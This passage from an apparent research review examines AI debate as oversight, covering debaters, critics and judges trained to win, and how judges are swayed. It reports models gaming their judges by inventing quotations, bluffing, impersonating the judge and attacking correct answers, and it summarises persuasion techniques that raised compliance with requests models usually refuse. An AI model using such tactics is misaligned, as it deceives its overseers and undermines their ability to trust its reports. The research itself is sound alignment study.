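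The comparison also assumes that judges read what they are given, but overloaded code reviewers like those He and colleagues studied may not. A reviewer who skims is harder to persuade with a long list of claims, but they may well approve the faulty work anyway.

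## Do models find such tricks anyway when they are rewarded for winning?

Models do learn persuasion tricks when rewarded for winning, even without being trained to imitate human debates. In experiments from 2026, critics rewarded for convincing a judge invented quotations, wrote in capitals and attacked correct answers. Cleaning the argument data therefore can't rule out such tricks. But rewarding models for winning doesn't always encourage tricks. In the experiment closest to the question of inheritance, debaters trained to win quoted more evidence, and their judge became more accurate.

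### Debaters and consultants that train to win

Arnesen and colleagues started with a version of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, that could read a whole story at once. They trained it to imitate their mixture of speeches by people and GPT-4 Turbo, then had it debate copies of itself about 1,252 questions. Over two rounds, the judge model scored about 15,000 pairs of speeches for the same side. They trained the consultants the same way, but without an opponent.

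The researchers used a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes the higher-scoring speech in each pair more likely. For debaters, its settings correspond to $\beta \approx 0.07$ in the earlier formula for ideal reward training, starting from the model after imitation. All else being equal, the odds of a habit appearing roughly double if it adds 0.05 to the judge's confidence, since $e^{0.05/0.07} \approx 2$. A habit that starts in one speech in a million would have to add 0.99, nearly the whole scale, to reach half of all speeches, and it would probably never appear in the 30,000 scored speeches. This training could therefore strengthen habits the model had after imitation, but it was unlikely to find rare ones.

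The debaters got much better at winning. The model trained only by imitation won 31% of debates against models from other stages of training, and the final model won 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' rewards never depended on which answer was correct. Chance alone would almost never produce such an increase.

| After training to win | Debaters | Consultants |
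|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | +4 points | No clear change |
| Quoted words | +96% | −70% (barely significant) |
| Correlation between win rates under two judges | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before reward training and about 50% after it, but was no more accurate. Judge accuracy averaged 68% over all stages. If it was 68% both before and after training, the judge went from accepting 54% of the consultants' true claims and 18% of their false ones to accepting 68% and 32%. Both rates rose by 14 points, as one would expect if the consultants had learned persuasion tricks and nothing that helps a judge.

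The consultants' speeches fit that reading. They quoted less than the debaters did, and 98% of what a final consultant quoted in its second speech repeated material from its first. The human consultants at New York University revealed more quotations than debaters did, so the models' habit probably came from the reward and not from imitation. But the human consultants faced judges who could ask for evidence, and the model's judge couldn't ask anything.

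The correlations in the table compare win rates under two judges: the one that scored the speeches in training, and GPT-4o, which was not trained to judge debates. Debaters that won more often under the first judge also tended to win more often under GPT-4o. The consultants' gains carried over much less, so some of their moves probably exploited quirks of the judge they had trained against. Agreement between two judges doesn't rule out tricks, since in other experiments models trained against one AI judge learned answers that deceived other AI judges too.

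The extra quotations are also weaker evidence of honesty than they seem. Both copies in the debate about the travelling family quoted the story accurately, but neither quotation settled the question. Still, judge accuracy rose, so what the debaters learned must have helped the judge more than it misled the judge.

The study can't show where any remaining tricks came from, because every debater and consultant first imitated the human transcripts. It had no comparison model trained without them or on GPT-4 Turbo's speeches alone. Earlier single-speech experiments by the same team give a few hints. Before any fine-tuning, the open models debated like school pupils and opened with "Good morning, judge". Imitating the human transcripts made them briefer, more combative and more likely to quote, but they also picked up slang. Adding GPT-4 Turbo's speeches reduced the slang, and reward training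 then made the consultants excessively formal. Slang and greetings aren't persuasion tricks, but they show that a style can appear at one stage and fade at the next.

### Critics that attack correct answers

Those debaters had to defend whichever answer they received. In 2026 Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and colleagues let the model choose its own answer, as the 2018 debate proposal intended. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem and another copy criticised it. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected the solution. In a longer version, the proposer could reply and the critic had the last word. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the model on human debates.

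The proposed solutions became more accurate over training. With the weaker judge, they improved more than when the judge saw no criticism, but less than when the proposer was rewarded directly for correct answers. The critic learned to call solutions inadequate, repeatedly and in harsh, emotive language, whatever their merits. In the longer version, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then reversed itself in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. After about 50 steps of training, the weaker judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

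Solutions can improve even under such a bad judge, as long as correct solutions earn more reward than wrong ones on average. For example, a judge who accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour mainly to the rules of their game. The critic always gained when the judge rejected a solution, lost nothing by lying, and spoke last. When they used Qwen itself as a stronger judge, the same pattern appeared more slowly. They expect to see it in other models too, but their published curves come from a single random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of these problems, and think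 this is why Wells's team limited it to 768 tokens of reasoning. The behaviour is interesting mainly because nobody asked for it, but more runs are needed to tell how often it arises.

### A solver with and without a critic

Google DeepMind's experiments used a harder set of problems and several training runs. Kenton and colleagues had a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model write solutions and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge saw only the solution in some runs, and in others it also saw a criticism from a second copy of the solver, which was trained alongside the first. Another run rewarded the solver for matching the correct answer, to show roughly how much improvement was possible.

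They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because a judge who accepted everything would seem to improve whenever the solver did.

Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions peaked and then declined. The solver learned to use authoritative language, skip difficult steps and declare some problems flawed. It also wrote comments in the voice of the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same training, and often just repeated the solver's steps.

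With a critic, the judge's correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the impersonation didn't appear. Solution accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy with a critic then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small difference in peaks because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. These figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate how certain the comparison is, because the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

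#### What the critics learned

The critic was prompted to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did. Prompting it for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instruction. The critic did learn some useful behaviour, such as pointing out steps that the solver really had skipped. It also complained about ambiguous wording in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Those complaints won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

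The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic mostly stopped examining the mathematics. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. In another version, the solver could reply to the critic, and it used the same emphatic style and made accusations against the critic. Yet the judge was more reliable with these replies than without them, and the solutions were more accurate. So counting tricks in a transcript isn't enough to tell whether a debate is working, at least if one only cares about the solutions.

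Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must make the best case whatever the facts. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, so a lying critic can still do its job. But they admit that their critic fell short of a good lawyer. It demanded that the judge find against a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". This is a much more serious problem for a developer who wants to use the critic itself as an oversight model, for example to review code, because the people reading its comments would meet the same bluffs as the judge.

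#### Why word limits help, and what they cost

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. The judge tended to trust longer text, and the accuracy of solutions collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but it lost reward if the text shown to the judge exceeded the limit. It was more aggressive at 150 words than at lower limits, and it occasionally dominated the game.

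A limit like this also restricts honest criticism. An error in one line of a long proof may take more than 100 words to explain, especially to a judge who couldn't have written the proof. Kenton and colleagues see this as a drawback and hope for rules that restrain the critic less. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Both ideas would work by changing which tactics are rewarded, not by changing the training data.

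#### Why tricks are easy to learn

One of Kenton's side experiments helps explain why reward leads to tricks so readily. The researchers trained on a fifth of the problems. A solver rewarded for correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. When the rewards came from the judge instead, much more of the gain carried over to new problems. The researchers think this is because the judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while the skill of solving one problem helps less with the next. A trick that works once will therefore keep earning reward. Imitation favours style over skill for much the same reason.

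The other experiment rewarded the critic based on the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved much more slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or its first impressions too firm. In the ordinary game, a critic that struggles to explain a real error can still be rewarded for persuading the judge of a false one.

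### Selecting arguments without training the model

Developers can also reward winning without changing the model, by keeping the highest-scoring of several outputs, as in the experiments on political persuasion. Researchers call this best-of-n selection. If a trick appears in a share $p$ of outputs, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of a model's outputs use a trick, twenty draws have a 64% chance of including it at least once. If one output in a million uses it, the chance is about 0.002%. Selection can therefore make a common trick more frequent, but it will hardly ever introduce a very rare one.

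*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used this method to approximate debate training with little compute. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 difficult questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, then 50 criticisms of each solution. An open model from Alibaba judged each combination of solution and criticism with a single word, and the researchers used the probability of "yes" as the score.

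On the programming questions, keeping the solutions that the judge rated highest raised the average rating but lowered accuracy. So Sonnet's ordinary output already contained solutions that were wrong but unusually convincing to this judge. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so judge hacking isn't inevitable even with a weak judge. Showing the judge an ordinary criticism of each solution prevented the decline in accuracy on the programming questions. Choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms barely improved accuracy further.

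If that result holds up, developers may not need to train critics to win, which would remove one source of tricks. But the experiment used so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit, and selection exerts less pressure than full training. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit in preliminary runs that kept the critic fixed while the solver learned.

One published example shows how hard it can be to tell a trick from good criticism. The question is about a random walk on a tree, and a solution gives a formula that happens to fit the sample case. One criticism describes tests on several small cases that show no mismatch, and it leaves the judge 59% in favour of the solution. Another states that the formula gives 6 where the right number is 4 and that this "definitively breaks the formula", and the judge's approval falls to zero.

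The formula is indeed wrong, but the right number is 5. The test case has three points in a row, and a walker starts in the middle and steps left or right at random until it has visited both ends. The first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes 4 more steps on average, for a total of 5. The judge reached the right verdict because of a very confident false statement. The losing criticism had calculated 6 for the same case and so wrongly confirmed the formula. A judge that scores only the verdict would reward the winner's bluff as much as a correct calculation.

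### Human feedback and convincing wrong answers

In an older study, Wen and colleagues tested how reward training affects arguments written for people. This is the second case in which a model learned to imitate human debaters before it was rewarded. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an early open model from Meta, on answers and arguments from the New York University debates, then rewarded it using models that predict human judgments. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a story. One version of reward training raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41% to 65%, and another raised it from 47% to 70%. The model's answers became barely more accurate.

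After imitation training, the model invented evidence that was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After reward training, its false evidence was more convincing, its arguments were more consistent, and its errors about cause and effect were harder to spot. It also picked out real fragments of the story to support wrong answers. Reward training seems to have amplified a fault that the model already had after imitation training.

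However, the experiment had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program kept only a small part of each story. Using GPT-4o to check, they estimated that 86% to 88% of questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The models that supplied the reward didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

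The cuts may also explain some of the invented evidence. Human debaters quoted passages from anywhere in a story. A model that sees only the beginning can still learn that a good argument contains quotations, but it has to make them up. This would be another case of copying the form of an argument without the knowledge behind it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer Llama model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during reward training, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so they haven't shown whether the repaired model would mislead people.

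Wen and his co-authors respond in a reply that appears with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that shortened texts are common in practice and that real supervisors don't have time to check long documents. That is a fair point about supervisors, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people, though they're better evidence of what happens when a model has no honest way to earn its reward. A debater that has to defend a wrong answer is in a similar position, even if it has read the whole story.

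### Does this make imitation unimportant?

The critics trained by Wells's and Kenton's teams found their tricks without a set of human debates to imitate. But these models had all learned from human text in pretraining, and that text is full of words in capitals, feigned agreement and sweeping dismissals. Reward may have amplified these habits instead of leading the models to discover them, so the results don't show that argument data hardly matters.

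Some of the tricks look more human than others. A critic that calls a proof inadequate without saying why could have learned to do so from online arguments or peer reviews. A human debater usually can't impersonate the judge by writing the verdict into the judge's notes, but this works on an AI judge because it receives the argument and its instructions as one stretch of text. Impersonation is therefore the best candidate for a trick that the model discovered. To confirm this, researchers would need to count how often each trick appears before reward training, and these studies don't report such counts.

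Research on mathematical reasoning gives some idea of how much reward can add. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reward training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. It cites experiments in which models given only a few attempts at a problem did better after reward training. With many attempts, the original models often caught up, because they could already produce successful solutions, though more rarely.

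The starting mixture can also determine which habit becomes dominant. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models on varying mixtures of worked solutions in different styles, then rewarded them for correct answers. Reward training tended to make one style dominant. With one mixture, the models soon switched to a style that had been less common in their output. When the researchers doubled a competing collection's share of the pretraining mixture, the models settled on that collection's style instead, although it had been less accurate at the start. If this happens even when models are rewarded for being correct, a habit from human argument could also survive competition with a better one.

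*Select and Improve* (2026) found that the training tasks also affect which kinds of reasoning a model uses. When the problems called for two kinds, the model came to use each about as often as it suited the problems. By analogy, a debater that has to defend wrong answers half the time gets plenty of practice in whatever tactics help it defend them.

There is also evidence that reward can produce new strategies. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), models learned to combine small simplifying steps into larger strategies that pretraining hadn't already taught them. They did this reliably only if pretraining had given enough weight to the right steps in the right places. If persuasion works similarly, a model could take emphasis, quotation and accusation from human text and combine them into a routine that no human text contains. Such a trick would be partly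 inherited and partly discovered. However, all of these experiments used reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and none rewarded a model for persuading anyone.

### When inherited habits would wash out

Wells and colleagues distinguish a debate's starting point from the forces that then act on it. The starting point includes the model's initial weights and the debaters' prompts. The forces include the order of turns, what each side can see and how the judge assigns rewards. They suspect that with enough training the starting point may stop mattering, so models that began with different habits would end up arguing alike. They also think the starting point could determine which of several stable patterns a debate settles into, and that it matters more in small experiments. They present these ideas as a loose way of thinking, not as a result.

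Suppose one model imitates human speeches and overstates its evidence in 30% of its own speeches, while another imitates a cleaned set of human speeches and overstates its evidence in 3%. Both then get the same reward training. To erase the initial difference, that training would have to bring both models to the same rate.

| Reward training | Human speeches | Cleaned speeches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3% |
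| Overstatement doesn't affect the reward | 30% | 3% |
| It adds 0.1 to the judge's confidence, with the penalty for drifting used by Arnesen and colleagues | 63% | 11% |
| It pays, with no penalty, and its odds grow by half each round: 10 rounds | 96% | 64% |
| The same after 20 rounds | 99.9% | 99% |

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting point, cleaning the data delays the trick by six or seven rounds but doesn't prevent it. The penalty makes the difference between the two models last however long training continues, because it applies throughout. Habits that don't affect reward also persist, and these may include many that mislead judges only slightly. If overstatement lowers a debater's reward, perhaps because opponents expose it, training will reduce it in both models.

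The calculation is simpler than real training, where the tricks that win may change as an opponent adapts. But it suggests that human argument data matters most when reward training is short or has a strong penalty, as in the work by Arnesen and colleagues. The data should matter less in long runs that push hard towards winning.

Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this by prompting the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and once it even wrote that it was supposed to. But with a normal judge and an ordinary critic, reward training overcame the instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy ended up close to that of an ordinary solver. They call this a mild test because a habit in the model's weights may be harder to remove than an instruction in its prompt.

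The critic's bad habits persisted when they were rewarded. In the experiment with the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong conclusion. The critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, and because the judge kept accepting its claims, reward training never corrected the behaviour.

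## Do AI judges fall for the same tricks as people?

AI judges share some human weaknesses. They accept more wrong answers when the answers come with a plausible explanation, and several classic techniques for influencing people also work on language models. But wording that sways one model often has no effect on another or makes it stricter, and some judge models favour features of a text that people slightly dislike. Most of the evidence shows only how closely AI judges resemble people. The work on preference labels comes closest to showing where a weakness came from.

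### How a judge could inherit a weakness

An AI judge doesn't have to argue, but it might inherit human listeners' susceptibility to persuasion tricks. One possible source is human text, such as online discussions with replies in which people defer to experts, warm to praise or yield to a confident tone. A model that learns to predict text learns which replies tend to follow which arguments.

Training on human verdicts can teach a model more directly to fall for the same tricks. If people accept 30% of false claims stated plainly and 45% of those stated confidently, a model that learns to predict their verdicts but can't check the claims will copy both rates.

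Training on preferences can make a weakness stronger. A reward model gives each answer a score $s$, and training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Suppose two answers differ only in that one contains a list, and the labels favour answers with lists 65.5% of the time. The best-fitting scores differ by a modest 0.64, but the answer with the list always scores higher. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will therefore choose the one with the list every time, even though the labels favour it in only about two-thirds of cases.

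*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, that answer was labeled as better 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

To test what reward models had learned from the collection, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more eager to agree with the user, or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and reward models scored the same pairs. On average across the five features, people slightly preferred answers with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly preferred answers with more (+0.36). Reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on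 jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on structure, which people also liked.

So the reward models didn't simply copy human taste, probably because some features occur together in ordinary answers. For example, an answer full of technical terms may also be better informed, and a labeller may choose it for its content. The labeller's reason can't always be inferred from the labels, so the model may learn to reward the terms themselves, a weakness the labeller didn't have. The labels also don't reflect only human taste, because models helped to produce part of the collection.

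General-purpose models used as judges showed a similar gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the excessively agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

### Techniques that work on people

The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised seven principles that make people more likely to say yes, such as authority, liking and commitment. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues applied them to requests that GPT-4o mini would usually refuse, and its compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. Their larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), covered 126,000 conversations with three newer models that reason before they answer, and compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. All seven principles had some effect. Commitment (getting agreement to something smaller first) raised compliance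 from 47% to 83%, while liking raised it only from 19% to 26%.

Meincke and colleagues think models most likely inherit this tendency both from training text, which contains countless examples of people yielding to these cues, and from human raters, who reward models for being polite and cooperative. They offer this as a plausible explanation but didn't test it, which would require comparing models with different training. Complying with a request is different from believing a claim, so the result is stronger evidence of a general likeness to people than of a weakness in judging.

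Only some AI models respond to persuasion tricks as people do. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested another well-known technique, in which someone asks for too much, accepts a refusal and then asks for less. It made four Anthropic models more compliant, but it made a fifth Anthropic model and the leading models from OpenAI and Google less compliant. All of these models learned from human text, so that alone can't explain why they reacted in opposite ways. Differences in later training probably matter a great deal.

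### Persuasive wording around wrong solutions

Experiments on grading come closer to what an oversight judge does. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six mathematics tests. Fourteen models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive wording unrelated to the mathematics. The table shows the average change in score for four of the models over all six tests, including those on which the score fell.

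| What the wording appealed to | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with past verdicts | +4.9% | +4.0% | +2.4% | +1.7% |
| Credit for effort | +2.6% | +2.6% | +2.1% | +1.6% |
| The judge's own role and values | +4.6% | +1.1% | +1.5% | about 0 |
| Expert authority | +4.6% | +0.9% | +1.4% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | +0.5% | +0.9% | +1.1% | −1.1% |
| Majority opinion | +0.6% | −0.4% | +1.4% | −4.5% |
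| Pity | −1.2% | −1.7% | +0.8% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, which is true in that some wording raised some of each judge's scores. But their averages for each kind of wording, such as 3.55% for consistency, count only the cases where the score went up. When the other cases are included, most of these appeals lowered GPT-4o's average score. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, since appeals to consistency raised the larger Qwen model's scores more than the smaller one's.

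The changes are also small. A 2% increase on a score of 3.5 is 0.07 points. Wrong solutions already averaged between 2.6 and 4.4 without the added wording, so the judges' failure to penalize errors mattered more than the wording, even if a partly correct solution deserves some marks. Small effects can still add up. Combining two kinds of wording raised the 14B model's scores by up to 10.6%, and reward training could strengthen any habit that slightly raises scores on every problem.

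Telling the same judge to ignore persuasion helped against some kinds of wording but did little against others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language ended up in its reasoning.

### Lower standards or weaker judgment?

All the solutions in that experiment were wrong, so it can't show whether the wording also made judges more generous to right answers. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether the judges became more lenient towards everything or less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

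*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, including charts and medical pictures. The judges always saw the image, but they saw the answer either alone or with a supporting explanation written by another model. Some explanations were ordinary justifications or step-by-step reasoning, and others used one of 41 deliberate persuasion techniques.

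| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The researchers used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse decisions made under uncertainty. Let $W$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, with $z(0.5)=0$. The judge's ability to tell right from wrong, $d'$, and its standard for acceptance, $c$, are

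$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(W) + z(R)\right]$$

A lower $c$ means a laxer standard. With the average rates in the table, an ordinary justification lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises $d'$ only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. When Cai and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each judge, $c$ fell by 0.39 on average, and the change in $d'$ was too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations made the judges more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right, which is the defining feature of a persuasion trick.

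Accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56% and 57%, because the judges also accepted more right answers, and the set contained nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. If nine answers in ten had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have lowered accuracy from about 46% to 36%. A developer who tests a judge on an even mixture could overlook a weakness that becomes serious on harder questions, where more answers are wrong.

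Irrelevant neuroscience has much the same effect on people, making them rate both good and bad explanations more highly. An explanation has to seem relevant to sway either people or AI judges. Generic text that said nothing about the question made the AI judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Persuasive flourishes added nothing on average. Three models rated how rhetorical each technique's arguments were, and the ratings were unrelated to how much the arguments reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers. These judges were most vulnerable to plainly worded appeals to plausibility.

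Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. In the main experiment, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included.

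### Committing to an answer first

Making a judge solve a problem before it reads a proposed solution may help when the judge can solve the problem but still accepts a wrong solution. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on a judge that training had made very unreliable. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

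Accuracy was that low because Zhou had prevented the model from writing out its reasoning before answering, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 9 points. The wrong answers that the judge came to accept were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic.

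Zhou then compared two instructions, keeping the answer being judged in view both times. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution independently, but 1.2% when told to write down its own answer first and accept only a match.

A judge that solves a problem independently will agree with a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets such problems wrong itself. This model's own error rate was about 7%, but it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers under the first instruction, so its supposed recalculations can't have been independent of the answer it was reading.

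#### When the judge is wrong too

The protection depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In Zhou's programming experiments, committing first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model wrote 96 programs for a task in each of two runs, and their scores came partly from simple tests and partly from the judge. On a task about merging intervals, 90 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored well but failed a set of hidden tests. The judge had praised the faulty line because it misread the task in the same way. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced both numbers to zero. On a task about reading durations, where the judge's own solution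 was wrong, committing first raised the number of such programs from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other.

Even the success may have been partly luck. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the method could have failed there if the judge had committed to a different solution. These are only two tasks, but they suggest an easy precaution, which is to have the judge solve sample problems with known answers before relying on it.

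An earlier answer doesn't reliably protect a judge from persuasion if the judge can still revise it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), models decided difficult appeal cases from the facts and then read an argument for the opposite result. Claude models changed their decision 31 to 59 percentage points more often when the conversation included their earlier decision than when they saw only the facts and the argument. GPT models changed theirs less often when it was included. The cases had no agreed right answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the contrast with Zhou's results suggests that the judge there resisted persuasion largely because a strict rule made it reject any answer that didn't match its own, whatever the explanation.

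Many oversight tasks don't allow such a rule. A judge in a debate about a hidden story has no basis for an answer before reading the arguments, and two good reviews of the same paper won't match word for word. Committing first works best on problems that have short answers and that the judge could solve alone, which are the ones where supervisors need the least help.

### Why a trick may fail on another judge

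Whether a rhetorical trick works can depend on quirks of one model. The judges that Cai and colleagues tested agreed very little about which of the 41 techniques worked best, with agreement of about 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical results. Each judge's own ranking also changed considerably between two sets of explanations that used the same techniques.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examined how persuasion works inside language models by studying attention heads, the parts that carry information from one place in the text to another. In multiple-choice questions, a few of these heads copied whichever option they attended to, and persuasive keywords redirected them from the right option to the wrong one. Restoring the most important heads to their normal state made the right answer much more probable again. The finding covers four families of open models,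 but only cases where persuasion had succeeded and the model replied with a single letter, so a judge that reasons at length may work differently.

If a trick works by attracting attention heads to certain words, it may fail on a model that learned to attend to other words. It may also fail on people, who can make similar-looking mistakes for different reasons. This would help explain why the consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained against one judge gained much less with another judge.

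Mistakes about the subject itself carry over better from one judge to another. After Zhou's training, judges from other companies that had taken no part in it also accepted more of the wrong answers. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three families agreed still passed 55% of the wrong ones. A tidy solution with a subtle error can mislead any judge that doesn't work through the arithmetic, but not one that understands the problem better. When the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge on Gozel's interval task, only 4 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. Haiku also solved the task itself in all three attempts.

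Judges can also inherit weaknesses from each other. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to copy a stronger judge's verdicts, then used the small judges to train other models. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, the models learned to score well with them but did worse with the stronger judge. When the small judges had also copied the stronger judge's reasoning, the models learned to give deceptive answers that scored well with the stronger judge too, and even with a separate commercial one. A second judge is therefore a weak check if it was used to train the first or was trained on similar data.

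We know less about whether answers that fool AI judges would fool people. In the legal study by Suttle and Lillis, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the pairs, so their choices don't provide a clear human standard to compare the AI judges with.

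Some tricks should work on only one kind of judge. A solver's impersonation of the judge worked on an AI judge, but a person would probably find it odd. AI and human weaknesses should overlap most where a trick hides information, as cherry-picking does, because neither kind of judge can see what was left out. These experiments added explanations, wording or faulty solutions, and none tested AI judges on selectively quoted evidence.

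## Does an opposing debater cancel the effect of the tricks?

A judge who hears an opposing debater is usually more accurate than one who hears a lone adviser, but the opponent cancels only part of the effect of persuasion tricks. Opponents help most when they can show the judge genuine evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see, and least when the judge is a model that doesn't check what it reads. Most of the experiments prompted ordinary assistants to debate, and none compared a single trick with and without an opponent. The results are therefore evidence about how far tricks mislead judges in general, not about tricks that came from human arguments.

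### The argument for cancellation

Suppose a judge compares the case for the right answer with the case for the wrong one. The difference varies from debate to debate along a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, and the judge picks the right answer whenever the difference is above zero. If a trick adds $a$ to the right side's case and $b$ to the wrong side's, judge accuracy is

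$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+a-b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Accuracy is 84% without any tricks, and it stays at 84% if both sides gain equally. A lone consultant faces no such correction. If the judge's impression of a claim averages 1 when it is true and −1 when it is false, a trick that adds 1 to both leads the judge to accept 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Accuracy falls from 84% to 74%.

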